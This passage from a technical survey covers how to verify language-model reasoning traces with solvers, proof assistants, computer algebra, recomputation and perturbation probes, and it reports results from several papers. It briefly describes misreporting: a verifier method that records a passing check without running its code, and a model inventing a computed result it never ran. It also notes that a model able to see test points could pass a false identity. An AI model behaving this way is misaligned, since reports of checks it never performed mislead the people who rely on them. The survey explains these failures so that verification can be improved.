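4. If they do neither, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common knowledge, and Z3 tests for entailment again.

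In their main example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023 for a benefit for children under 21 who live with a parent. One step in the trace is that Charlie is at most 18. This does not follow from his birth year alone, because the solver has no information about how ages relate to birth years. The model therefore supplies a premise from common knowledge, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 is 18, the step now passes. A later step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the benefit rule, and the conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows.

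Feng and colleagues add that if the trace had claimed Charlie was at most 15, the system would report the claim as inconsistent with the premise about ages. This is a mistake, because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18. The claim would be true if Charlie were 12 and false if he were 17, and both ages satisfy the premise. The premise therefore neither contradicts nor entails the claim, so by the system's own rules the step is "ungrounded", the label for a claim without enough support.

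Refuting the claim also requires a lower limit: a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. Together with the upper limit, this makes Charlie 17 or 18, which rules out "at most 15". Anyone who knows how birthdays work can see that the claim is false, but a solver can't refute it unless the lower limit is among its premises.

The same thing happened in one of the real traces in the paper. The question came with a list of invented facts about animals, and the model remarked in passing that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats another. The system marked this step as ungrounded. In fact the list also has the rabbit eating the dog, so the remark was false and a solver with that fact would have refuted it. The system had collected only the premises that the trace seemed to need. (The remark did no harm, and the trace reached the right answer.)

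### Passing traces and correct answers

Feng and colleagues tested the system on three datasets. ProofWriter has short lists of invented facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. A trace passed if every step passed. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures and does not appear in the paper.

| Collection | Traces that passed | Right answers, passing traces | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, other traces |
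|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

The paper uses "precision" to mean the share of passing traces that reach the right answer. It does not measure precision in the earlier sense, which concerns refuted steps.

On ProofWriter, passing is good evidence that an answer is right. It raises the probability from 75.8% to 94.1%, based on about 180 passing traces. On BioASQ the increase is 2.9 points, or two or three more right answers among about 86 passing traces, which could easily be chance. On SARA the increase is about four more right answers among 56. Part of the increase may also come from easy questions, which tend to need shorter traces with fewer steps that could fail.

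Failing the check is much weaker evidence about the answer. On BioASQ and SARA, about four in five of the traces that failed still had the right answer, almost the same share as among all traces. This makes sense because the most common reason for failure was a missing premise, not a contradiction. Treating every failure as a refutation would throw away most of the correct answers.

A pass also depends on premises that the language model supplied. In the benefits example, the premise for the first step is identical to the step, which is harmless because the question contains the same facts. But a model that can add any premise can support any claim. Feng and colleagues therefore had a model judge review the premises. On the tax questions, the judge accepted 93.5% of the premises attributed to the source text as well grounded, but only 83.9% of those taken from common knowledge.

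### Contradictory premises

Contradictory premises entail every statement (the principle of explosion), so an entailment test based on them accepts any claim. Suppose a faulty translation gives Charlie two birth years, 2005 and 2008. A person has only one birth year, so no assignment can make all the premises true. To test whether Charlie is 40, the program adds the negation of that claim and runs the solver to search for an assignment. The solver finds none, so the program reports that the premises entail the claim. It would report the same for the claim that Charlie is *not* 40.

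If the premises contradict each other, the result for every later step depends on which test runs first. A system that tests for entailment first would pass them all, including the wrong ones, while a system that tests for contradiction first, as Feng and colleagues' does, would refute them all. The remedy is to use the solver to check that the premises can all be true before testing any step against them, which their system does each time it considers a new premise.

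Contradictions can also come from the translation software. When this system's translator cannot express a phrase, it inserts the formula "false" as a placeholder. The system then adds the missing vocabulary and tries again, up to three times, before it labels the step untranslatable. If a placeholder were accidentally left among the premises, it would make them contradictory, just as Charlie's two birth years do.

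A step can also contradict a premise that the model supplied. One BioASQ question asks whether connexin hemichannels (pores in cell membranes) could deliver drugs. In its trace, the model noted that these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and concluded that they are permeable to large therapeutic molecules. The system reported a contradiction between these two statements and a premise the model had supplied, that every large therapeutic molecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons. If some of these molecules weigh less, the error is in the premise, not the trace.

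### Errors in translation

A solver proves things only about the formulas it is given, and a language model usually writes those formulas. One wrong formula can make the solver refute a correct step and accept a false one. For example, a law school admission puzzle has six technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. Yolanda repairs televisions and VCRs, and Zane repairs more types of machine than Yolanda, so Zane must repair all three. If the translation swapped the two names in the second condition, the solver would refute the correct step that Zane repairs all three types, since Yolanda cannot repair more than three. It would also accept the false step that Zane repairs fewer types than Yolanda.

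*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) uses this puzzle to show a subtler error. One condition is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation requires only that there is at least one type that they do not both repair. Under that formula, Stacy and Yolanda could both repair televisions, and a step claiming this would pass a check for contradictions. The correct step, that Stacy does not repair televisions, could no longer be proved.

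Raza and Milic-Frayling test the translation on concrete cases to catch such errors. A language model writes one example that the condition allows, such as Stacy repairing radios and Yolanda repairing televisions, and one that it forbids, such as both repairing televisions. The translation passes only if the solver finds the first example compatible with the formula and the second incompatible. The faulty formula fails because it allows the second example.

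The method tests the translation of a whole problem, not single steps. With GPT-4, it verified 21.7% of 230 law school questions, or about 50. Of these answers, 94% matched the answer key, and all were right once the researchers corrected errors in the key. On ProofWriter, it verified 75.2% of the questions, and 98.7% of those answers matched the key. A pass is therefore very strong evidence here, but nearly four in five answers to the harder law school questions remain unverified, including most of the correct ones. The same model writes the formula and the examples, so a misreading of the original sentence can affect both.

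*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each trace twice into Prolog, a language for logical rules. One translation stays close to the text, and the other starts from a stricter restatement that spells out hidden assumptions. If the two programs differ on the facts or on what a step claims, or if an apparent error disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable, the system attributes the problem to the translation and not the reasoning. It then tests the remaining steps for contradiction and entailment. If the premises don't entail a step, the system can return a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the step is false.

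On 240 human-reviewed traces, the system had an F1 score of 70.7 at separating sound traces from flawed ones. Translation errors fell from 20.1% before correction to almost none after three rounds. But that count includes only syntax errors, and a program can run even if it represents the step incorrectly. Both translations also come from the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared error.

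### Finding claims in a running trace

Extracting claims is hard when a trace contains guesses, abandoned attempts and revisions, as those of recent reasoning models do, because it is often unclear which claims the model has kept. The puzzle program avoids this by requiring the model to write one claim at a time in a fixed format. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely and queries a copy of it to extract its claims.

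One system copies the model and its trace so far at regular intervals, and prompts the copy to list the values that a check needs, such as the moves made in a maze. The original model keeps writing while ordinary code tests these values against the rules of the task. The code returns "true", "false", or "unknown" if the trace does not yet contain enough information. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything written since the copy was made and resumes from that point with an explanation of the error.

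Extraction errors were rare, affecting 0.04% of the states in the maze task and none of about 14,600 calls to outside software. Moves and function calls are easy to extract because they have a definite form. The error rate is likely to be higher for deductions in ordinary prose. Bhat and colleagues show mathematically that checking does not make a compliant trace less likely if extraction errors only hide violations and never make a correct state look like a violation. This assumes that feedback on real violations works at least as well as leaving the model to recover by itself. The result does not extend to false alarms, because they interrupt sound reasoning.

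### Proofs and failed proofs in Lean

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every inference in it follows fixed logical rules. Lean can express far more mathematics than a solver like Z3 can handle automatically, but someone has to write the proof. Here a language model writes it and Lean checks it.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied Lean to single steps of mathematical solutions. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the goal. GPT-4o writes this statement in Lean, and a separate model searches for a proof. Each step ends in one of four states:

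- The step needs no verification, for instance because it only repeats something.
- The translation fails.
- Lean accepts a proof.
- The translation succeeds, but the search finds no proof.

None of these four states refutes the step. A proof search can fail because the step is wrong, because the translation misstates a correct step, or because the prover runs out of attempts. Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 formal statements of steps and report that existing provers prove more than 80% of them with a few attempts per statement. It is impossible to tell from the failures alone how many of the remaining steps were wrong. They therefore treat the four states as noisy evidence. A small neural network turns the states of a whole trace into one score, which they combine with the score of a process reward model to choose among five candidate solutions.

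A proof that a step is false is much stronger evidence against it than a failed search for a proof, which refutes nothing. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) searches for a proof of each selected step and a proof of its negation at the same time. For example, Lean can verify that the claim "if a² is less than b², then a is less than b" is false for a = 1 and b = −2, since 1 is less than 4 but not less than −2. This proves the negation and refutes the claim as translated into Lean, although the original step would be correct if a and b were lengths.

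The system marks a step as passed if Lean accepts a proof of it, refuted if Lean accepts a proof of its negation, and unchecked if neither search succeeds or the translation into Lean fails. To reduce translation errors, a model translates each Lean statement back into English and compares it with the original step. This catches an omitted condition only if the model detects the difference.

Ospanov and colleagues also store steps that have passed and include up to three of them as hypotheses when they test a later step. This lets a long argument build on earlier results, but it brings back the danger of contradictory hypotheses, from which Lean would accept a proof of any claim. Searching for proofs of both a claim and its negation offers some protection, because finding both would be a clear sign that something is wrong with the hypotheses.

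Across four collections of problems, the system raised the underlying models' accuracy by 23% on average. On AIME 2025, a competition for US high school students, accuracy rose by 40%, with 80% less computation than methods based on reward models. These results concern final answers, so they do not show how often a verdict on a step was right, or how much of the gain came from refutations rather than from confirmed steps that the model could build on. Liu and colleagues found Lean well suited to algebra and number theory but less so to geometry and combinatorics.

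Lean can verify checks in addition to reasoning steps. Bhat and colleagues had a language model write a formal version of the rules for a telecom support agent, a program that checks whether they are followed, and a proof that the program implements the formal rules. A person then only has to compare the formal rules, not the program, with the original text. With these checks, the agent scored 83.8% on a benchmark of support tasks, compared with 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated by hand and 32.2% without checks.

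### Claims about code

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to check a model's claims about computer code. The model judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent, for 20 pairs chosen by hand. A second call to a model listed facts about the code, such as which values reach which variables, and a logic program tested whether these facts were enough to prove equivalence. The model misjudged eight pairs, and the check caught six of these errors. It also rejected three of the 12 correct judgements.

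In one of the errors, the model wrongly assumed that two library functions, "has_value" and "IsEmpty", always give opposite answers. The check reported that the two pieces of code were not equivalent, which happened to be right. But it had only failed to prove them equivalent, because it treats functions with different names as different, and had not found an input on which the two programs disagree. In another pair, a programmer had rewritten a switch statement as a chain of if and else. The two versions do the same thing, but the check rejected them too, because its vocabulary of facts could not express why they agree.

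The model called 12 pairs equivalent and was wrong about six of them. All nine of the check's rejections were among these 12 pairs, and they included all six errors. A program that rejected every claim of equivalence would have caught the same errors, but it would have rejected six correct judgements instead of three. The check improves on that program by correctly proving the other three pairs equivalent.

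Sistla and colleagues also tested the check on a second task, which had a more accurate label. The model explained 20 memory bugs five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The check, which could answer only "yes" or "don't know", confirmed 18 of the valid explanations and none of the other 12. Many of the failures occurred because the model left out facts when extracting them from its own explanation. Combining the facts from five extractions raised the number of confirmed explanations to 36.

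In both tasks, the logic program tested whether the listed facts supported the conclusion, but not whether those facts were true of the code. Sistla and colleagues leave that second check to future work. If the model misreads a line and records the misreading as a fact, the conclusion can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

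## Recomputing a step with another tool

The most direct way to test a calculation in a step is to redo it with a program. The errors this can expose depend on how much of the original work the program repeats and how much it replaces.

Suppose a trace has to find the chance of rolling at least one six in four throws of a die. The model multiplies the chance for a single throw by four, runs a line of Python that computes 4 × 1/6, and reports 0.667. The right answer is 0.518, because the multiplication counts a series with two sixes twice. A checker can redo this step in three ways:

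- It can run the same code again, which gives 0.667. A rerun exposes a trace that misreports its own output, for instance because the model made up a result without running anything. It also exposes results that change from run to run, as in a simulation with too few random throws.
- It can evaluate the same formula in another tool, such as a spreadsheet, which also gives 0.667. A second tool exposes faults and rounding errors in the first one.
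- It can solve the problem afresh by another method. Listing all 1,296 possible outcomes and counting the 671 that contain a six gives 0.518, which refutes the step.

Recomputing a step exposes a wrong formula only if the tool uses a different method, and even a different method can repeat a misreading of the problem. Suppose the problem asks for the chance of *exactly* one six in four rolls of a fair die, which is 0.386, but the model writes "at least one" in its notes. A program that counts outcomes from those notes will confirm the wrong answer, 0.518.

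Two tools can also disagree when neither is faulty. Excel evaluates −2^2 as 4 because it applies the minus sign first, while Python evaluates −2**2 as −4. The disagreement shows that the formula was ambiguous, but not which reading was intended. Agreement is weak evidence that a step is correct if it means only that the code ran, because plain Python often executes flawed reasoning without an error message, as the comparison with typed steps showed.

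### Testing an identity at sampled values

Many steps in algebra claim that two expressions are equal for every value of a variable. A program can test such a claim by substituting numbers, as the SymPy checker described earlier does. For example, the false identity (x + 1)² = x² + 1 passes at x = 0, where both sides are 1. Substituting x = 1 refutes it, because the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

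For polynomials, one can calculate the maximum chance that a false identity passes the check. The two sides of the example differ by 2x, which is zero only at x = 0. In general, a polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has at most as many zeros as its degree. If the two sides differ by a polynomial of degree 10 and the program picks x at random from 1,000 values, the sides are equal for at most 10 of those values, so the chance of a false pass is at most 1%.

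The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. Let P be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. Then

Pr[P = 0] ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in the set. For example, (x + y)² = x² + y² is false, and its sides differ by 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y each come from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the difference is zero for 199 of the 10,000 pairs. That is 1.99%, just under the bound of 2%. Fresh samples multiply the bound, so three independent pairs leave a chance of at most 8 in a million.

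The proof deals with one variable at a time. If k is the highest power of x in P, the coefficient of xᵏ is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − k, so by the same argument it vanishes with a chance of at most (d − k)/|S|. If it doesn't vanish, what remains is a polynomial of degree k in x alone, which is zero with a chance of at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

A working checker may not meet the lemma's conditions. The samples have to be random. A program that always tried x = 0 and x = 1 would accept x² = x every time, and a model with access to the test points could pass with a false identity. The arithmetic also has to be exact, and the difference between the two sides has to be a polynomial whose degree is small compared with the number of values in S.

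Expressions other than polynomials have no such guarantee. The claim that sin(πx) = 0 passes at every whole number, and √(x²) = x passes for every positive sample. Negative samples refute the second claim, but wrongly if x is a length, as in the earlier example. The translation must therefore include the range to sample from.

A pattern in whole numbers can fail in the same way. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of mathematics done with Anthropic's Claude. One proposed formula, 2b − 3, matched a quantity in the game Chomp for b = 2 through 6. At b = 7 the formula gives 11, but the true value is 12. The five matches would have proved the formula if the quantity had been a polynomial of degree four or less, but there was no reason to assume this.

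### Rounding, tolerance and undefined values

Computers usually store a decimal number to about 16 digits, so rounding can make the two sides of a true equation differ slightly. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.3 differ by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A checker that tests for exact equality would refute the correct step 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it needs a tolerance.

A loose tolerance lets wrong values pass. If the program accepts any difference below 0.002, it will accept 22/7 as the value of π. It will also accept 0.0015 in place of 0.0001, though it is 15 times too large. Measuring the difference relative to the size of the numbers solves that problem but creates another when the correct value is zero, because any error is then infinitely large in relative terms.

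Rounding can lose the digits that a subtraction depends on. Floating-point arithmetic gives 0 instead of 1 for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ because it can't store the extra 1. No tolerance setting fixes this, but computing with exact fractions and whole numbers does, though more slowly.

An expression may be undefined at some sampled values. The two sides of (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x + 1 are equal wherever both are defined, but the left side is undefined at x = 1, so a checker should discard that sample and draw another. The identity ln(x²) = 2 ln x is harder to handle. At x = −3, a computer algebra system may return a real number for the left side and a complex number for the right, which would lead the checker to refute a step that is correct in a problem where x is positive.

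Padhi records two false negatives of this sort in code that Claude wrote. In one, floating-point division corrupted every entry of a matrix, and the solver reported that no solution existed. In the other, the code truncated fractions to whole numbers, so a correct formula with half-integer coefficients failed the test against its own data.

### Correcting equations as the model writes them

Elimelech and colleagues' SymPy checker applies sampled testing to each equation as soon as the model completes it. The model runs on a GPU and the checker on a CPU, so neither waits for the other. Each check is fast enough that the model has usually written very little more by the time the result arrives.

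If an equation fails, the system deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty line but keeps the line itself. It then adds a short correction, phrased as if the model had noticed the mistake. The correction starts with "Wait" and gives the numerical values of the two sides, with a note that the step needs redoing. It doesn't include the right equation or a new strategy. The model continues from there, and the system intervenes at most three times per question. Deletions average between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model.

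Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Each model attempted every problem five times with the checker and five times without. An answer counted as flagged if at least one of its equations failed. For the runs without the checker, the researchers applied the same test after the model had finished.

| Model | Accuracy without checker | Accuracy with checker | Flagged answers | Gain among flagged answers |
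|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53–55% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41–42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 6.0 points |

Among unflagged answers, accuracy did not measurably change for any model. Flagged answers account for nearly all of each model's overall gain. For Qwen3-30B, 54% of answers were flagged and accuracy among them rose by 10.2 points, which contributes 5.5 of the 5.6 points gained overall. The answers became 6–7% longer, mostly because the models redid the faulty steps.

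The gains were largest on problems that a model could sometimes solve. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the plain model had solved in one to three of four other attempts. This makes sense because a correction can fix a slip but adds no knowledge, so it can't help much with a problem that the model never solves.

A flag is weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. Without the checker, 37.6% of Qwen3-30B's answers were wrong, and the test found a failed equation in at most 72% of those, or 27% of all answers. But it flagged more than half of all answers, so about half of the flagged answers were right. Some of these flags must mark slips that the model later corrected or that didn't affect the result. Others are probably false refutations, but the study doesn't count either group.

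It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the two numerical values in the correction. The correction starts with "Wait", and in Tsui's experiments that word alone made models fix many errors they had otherwise left uncorrected. Inserting only "Wait" at the same places and comparing the results would separate the effect of the word from that of the values. The check contributes in either case because it determines where the model is interrupted.

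### Stating the target before choosing a tool

A checker can build a new test of the answer from the problem itself instead of reading equations from a trace. Models often do this by writing a verification program straight away. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMTFV* that this mixes two jobs, deciding what must be true and writing correct code, so when a test goes wrong it is hard to tell which job caused the error.

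The system separates requesting a computation from writing its code. The model first writes a short request that lists the context, the mathematical object to examine and the result to return. In a second call, the model picks a tool, such as SymPy, a routine that lists combinations, exact fraction arithmetic or the solver Z3, and writes the code. Python runs the code, and the model continues its original reasoning with the result.

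One of their examples has a chocolate bar that costs c and a vanilla bar that costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, and Kevin buys five chocolate bars. The candidate answer for the total is 8c + 6. The request treats c as a symbol and asks for the simplified form of

c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6).

If the candidate is right, the result must be 0. SymPy returns c, so the check refutes the candidate. The correct total is 9c + 6. The two totals differ by c, so a check that sampled only c = 0 would have passed the wrong one.

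SymPy's exactness doesn't ensure that the request matches the problem. If the model had misread Kevin's five bars as four in both the answer and the request, the difference would have simplified to 0. A person can compare a short request with the problem in a few seconds, which is much harder with a page of code.

When an answer fails its test, a model tries to revise it. If the revision leaves the answer unchanged, the system revises the test instead, in case the test was too narrow or wrong. This continues for up to three rounds. Across seven model configurations and 170 competition problems, the system corrected 18.4% of the initially wrong answers and made 2.8% of the right ones wrong. ProgCo-Py, a rival method that writes Python tests directly, corrected 12.2% and made 4.2% wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points with the system and 4.7 with ProgCo-Py.

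This takes far more tokens and time than testing equations as they appear. Zou and colleagues found that it took about 200,000 tokens and four minutes per problem with DeepSeek-Flash, one of the models they used, though ProgCo-Py took five times as long.

They also report fewer cases in which a local check passes although the final answer is wrong. They give no rate for this, only four examples in which their system succeeded and its rivals did not. The examples show how a check can be correct but too narrow. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest number that meets certain conditions, and the first answer was 155. It meets some of the conditions, so a check of only those would accept it, but the smallest valid number is 110. In another problem, the task was to find a count, and the first answer, 764, came from reasoning that considered only some of the valid cases. Listing every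 case gives 16.

In one example, the task is to add the fractional parts of aⁿ/97 for all whole numbers a and n from 1 to 96, 9,216 terms in all, and round the sum. Each fractional part is r/97, where r is the remainder when aⁿ is divided by 97. The first solution assumed that for every exponent n, the remainders for a = 1 to 96 add up to 1 + 2 + … + 96 = 4,656. Over all 96 exponents, that gives 96 × 4,656/97 = 4,608, but the right answer is 4,529.

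The assumption fails for three of the 96 exponents (32, 64 and 96). At n = 96, every remainder is 1, so the remainders add up to 96 instead of 4,656. A spot check at five random exponents would miss all three failures about 85% of the time.

ProgCo, an earlier version of the rival method without Python feedback, wrote a correct loop for the whole sum. Running that loop gives 4,529, which refutes the answer, but ProgCo did not run it. It predicted that the result would match and recorded a pass. ProgCo-Py wrote code that divides the enormous powers directly, but floating-point arithmetic could not handle them, so it fell back on reviewing the original argument and accepted the same false assumption. Both methods recorded a successful verification without an independent computation. Zou and colleagues' system avoided this by asking the tool for the exact sum of the remainders as well as a verdict.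 The tool returned 439,312, which divided by 97 rounds to 4,529.

### Executed calculations and audited deductions

Most traces mix calculations with deductions in words, and a program can run only the calculations. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts the whole trace into a structured record and uses a different test for each type of step. A calculation such as "x = 2 × 15" becomes an expression that a program evaluates and compares with the value in the trace. Each deduction must be recorded with its premises and a rule, such as "if A then B", and a language model judges whether the conclusion follows. A program also confirms that every premise comes from the problem or an earlier step, and tests any constraint that can be written as a formula, such as a ban on a robot entering a certain square.

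The share of checking that is mechanical depends heavily on the subject. On AIME 2025 problems, the program handled 80.7% of the tests on calculations and models handled the rest. On CLUTRR, a collection of stories from which the model must infer family relationships, the program handled 2.8%.

To see whether execution mattered, Zhong and colleagues built a version in which a model judged the calculations and constraints too.

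| Task | Calculation tests run by program | Accuracy with execution | Accuracy with model judgement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small | 62.3% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot planning, medium | 66.0% | 91% | 84% |
| Robot planning, large | 71.2% | 82% | 77% |
| Family relationships | 2.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The difference on AIME is only two of 30 problems. The planning results are stronger evidence, with 271 successes in 300 tasks compared with 260. Execution seems to help most in longer plans, where a judge has more chances to overlook a wrong position or direction.

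The complete system accepted 9.7% of the faulty grade-school solutions from ProcessBench and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by about nine. These rates are for execution and judgement combined, so they don't show how reliable execution is alone.

The design also guards against a translator that leaves a rule out of the formal version because the trace breaks it, which would hide the error. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues use one model call to extract the facts and constraints from the problem before another call receives the trace. This raised the success rate in robot planning from 88.4% to 94.7%, but made the result on family relationships slightly worse.

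This protection is incomplete because the model is instructed in the second call to add any further assumptions that the trace relies on, which can let a convenient false assumption back in. The same model also does the extraction, the translation and the judging. When the researchers had a model rate translations for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 10, the average was 7.72 where the system's verdict was right and 7.55 where it was wrong, so the rating gives almost no warning of a bad translation.

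### Shared error

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formulas are mistranslated and that the tool that evaluates them miscalculates one of the others, so 51 results are wrong. Evaluating the formulas in a second tool will probably expose the miscalculation, which would cut the error rate from 5.1% to 5.0%. It won't expose the mistranslations, because both tools will evaluate the same wrong formulas correctly and agree on the results.

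Translating each step a second time could help much more. If each translation is wrong for 5% of the steps and the mistakes are independent, both are wrong for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the steps. But if the second translation is wrong for 40% of the steps that the first gets wrong, both are wrong for 2%, eight times as many. The second translator's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the steps where the first one fails.

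Two wrong translations may give different results. The difference is a warning, but it doesn't show which result, if either, is right. A shared mistake is more dangerous because the results can then agree, leaving the error undetected.

### How often separate versions fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote decides each output. The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, with 27 programmers at two universities who wrote versions of a program for a missile-defence decision without contact with each other. Across a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have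 if their failures were independent. A few types of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 screening tests, and the researchers then ran them on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

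Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, a typical group of three would have failed less than once in a million inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed about 415 times each, which is no better than a single program. Whether voting helped depended almost entirely on whether two members of the group had the same fault.

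Other recent work suggests that changing the model matters more than changing the language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Pairs of programs shared far more failures than would be expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would be expected to share one failure if their failures were independent.

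A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain the vote would have given if the programs had failed independently, and the percentage fell below 30% when the same model had written all five. Two checks written by one model, first in Python and then in Rust, are therefore only weakly independent. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

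Models that answer questions directly also make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, random choice would lead them to the same wrong option a third of the time, but one pair of closely related models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models. The higher agreement between accurate models is a problem for using one strong model to check another.

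In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

Comparing executed code with a solution in prose should expose more errors, since the two differ in form. Lin, Pei and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to filter training data in *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*. They had a model turn a program into a word problem and then solve the problem in prose without seeing the program. They kept the example only if the prose answer matched the program's output and a model judged the two lines of reasoning consistent.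 In samples of 100,000 examples, filtering raised the share with a correct answer from about 88% to 93%, as judged by another model. Some of the remaining errors probably came from word problems that had no proper solution, which made up about 3% of the examples after filtering.

Padhi describes cases in which computer algebra systems failed but doesn't give failure rates. One library routine failed on the examples in its own documentation. Padhi caught the fault by testing every new tool on a solved problem, and requiring exact agreement, before using it on an open one. Padhi also doesn't count comparing two constructions as validation if they rely on the same assumptions. Where possible, Padhi computed a quantity twice, using methods that had no machinery in common.

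One of those calculations shows how hard it is to separate two routes completely. Padhi needed the limit of a slowly converging sequence and first estimated it as 0.5212860373 with a standard extrapolation method. The estimates had seemed to settle, but this one was wrong from the eighth significant digit. A longer run gave 0.5212860591, and a second extrapolation method, which rests on different assumptions, agreed to about eleven decimal places. But both methods started from the same sequence, so comparing their results could not have exposed an error in its terms. Padhi checked for such errors by comparing the program's first seventeen terms with published values.

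## Changing the inputs and searching for counterexamples

A wrong method can give the right answer for particular numbers. Suppose Mia has 2 red marbles and 2 blue ones, and a trace multiplies 2 by 2 to find the total. The answer of 4 is right, and recomputing the product confirms it. Changing the problem to 3 red marbles exposes the error, because the same method then gives 6 instead of 5.

A checker should work without the answer to the changed question, since it would hardly need the trace if it had that answer. It can compare the answers to related questions, or search for an input on which a general claim is plainly false.

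### Relations between answers

Software testers often work with programs whose correct output nobody knows, such as a route planner for a large city. In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. If every street is open in both directions, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. If the planner gives 12 km one way and 14 km the other, the tester can tell that at least one length is wrong without knowing the correct one.

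The expected relation between two answers can hold even when both are wrong. For example, a route planner whose map lacks a bridge would give the same overlong route in both directions.

Word problems have such relations too. For example, doubling every price on a shopping list must double the bill. A person normally has to write a relation for each type of problem.

### Running a trace on changed numbers

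*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) takes the relation from the trace instead. The equations in a trace describe a procedure that also predicts an answer for other numbers.

Suppose a room has 12 tables with 5 chairs each, 7 of the chairs are broken, and the question is how many are usable. A correct trace computes 12 × 5 = 60 and 60 − 7 = 53. The test, which Hegde calls a probe, has four stages:

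1. Software turns the equations into a small program by replacing the numbers with variables: tables times chairs per table, minus broken chairs.
2. It changes one quantity in the question, for example from 12 tables to 20.
3. It runs the program on the new numbers, which gives 93.
4. It asks the model the changed question once and compares the two answers.

If the model also answers 93, the trace passes. Any other answer refutes it. The probe never uses the correct answer to either question.

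Suppose the trace had added 12 and 5 to get 17, then subtracted 7 to get 10. Both equations are true, so recomputation would pass them. The program built from this trace predicts an answer of 18 for 20 tables. If the model multiplies this time and answers 93, the mismatch refutes the trace.

The probe runs only if the change is likely to be informative. A trace must use the quantity, the number must occur only once in the question, and the replacement must differ from the other numbers there. The new question must also make sense, so it can't refer to half a table, and the predicted answer must change. The software matches numbers by value, which remains a weakness. If a trace multiplies by 7 because a week has seven days, and the question also mentions 7 broken chairs, the software will treat the two as the same quantity.

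Hegde tested the probe on 1,319 grade-school word problems with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that solved 27.8% of them on its first attempt. A valid change existed for 937 problems (71.0%). For 847 of these, the software could also read the model's first trace, so the probe gave a verdict on 64% of all first traces.

| Verdict | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
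| Passed | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All tested | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

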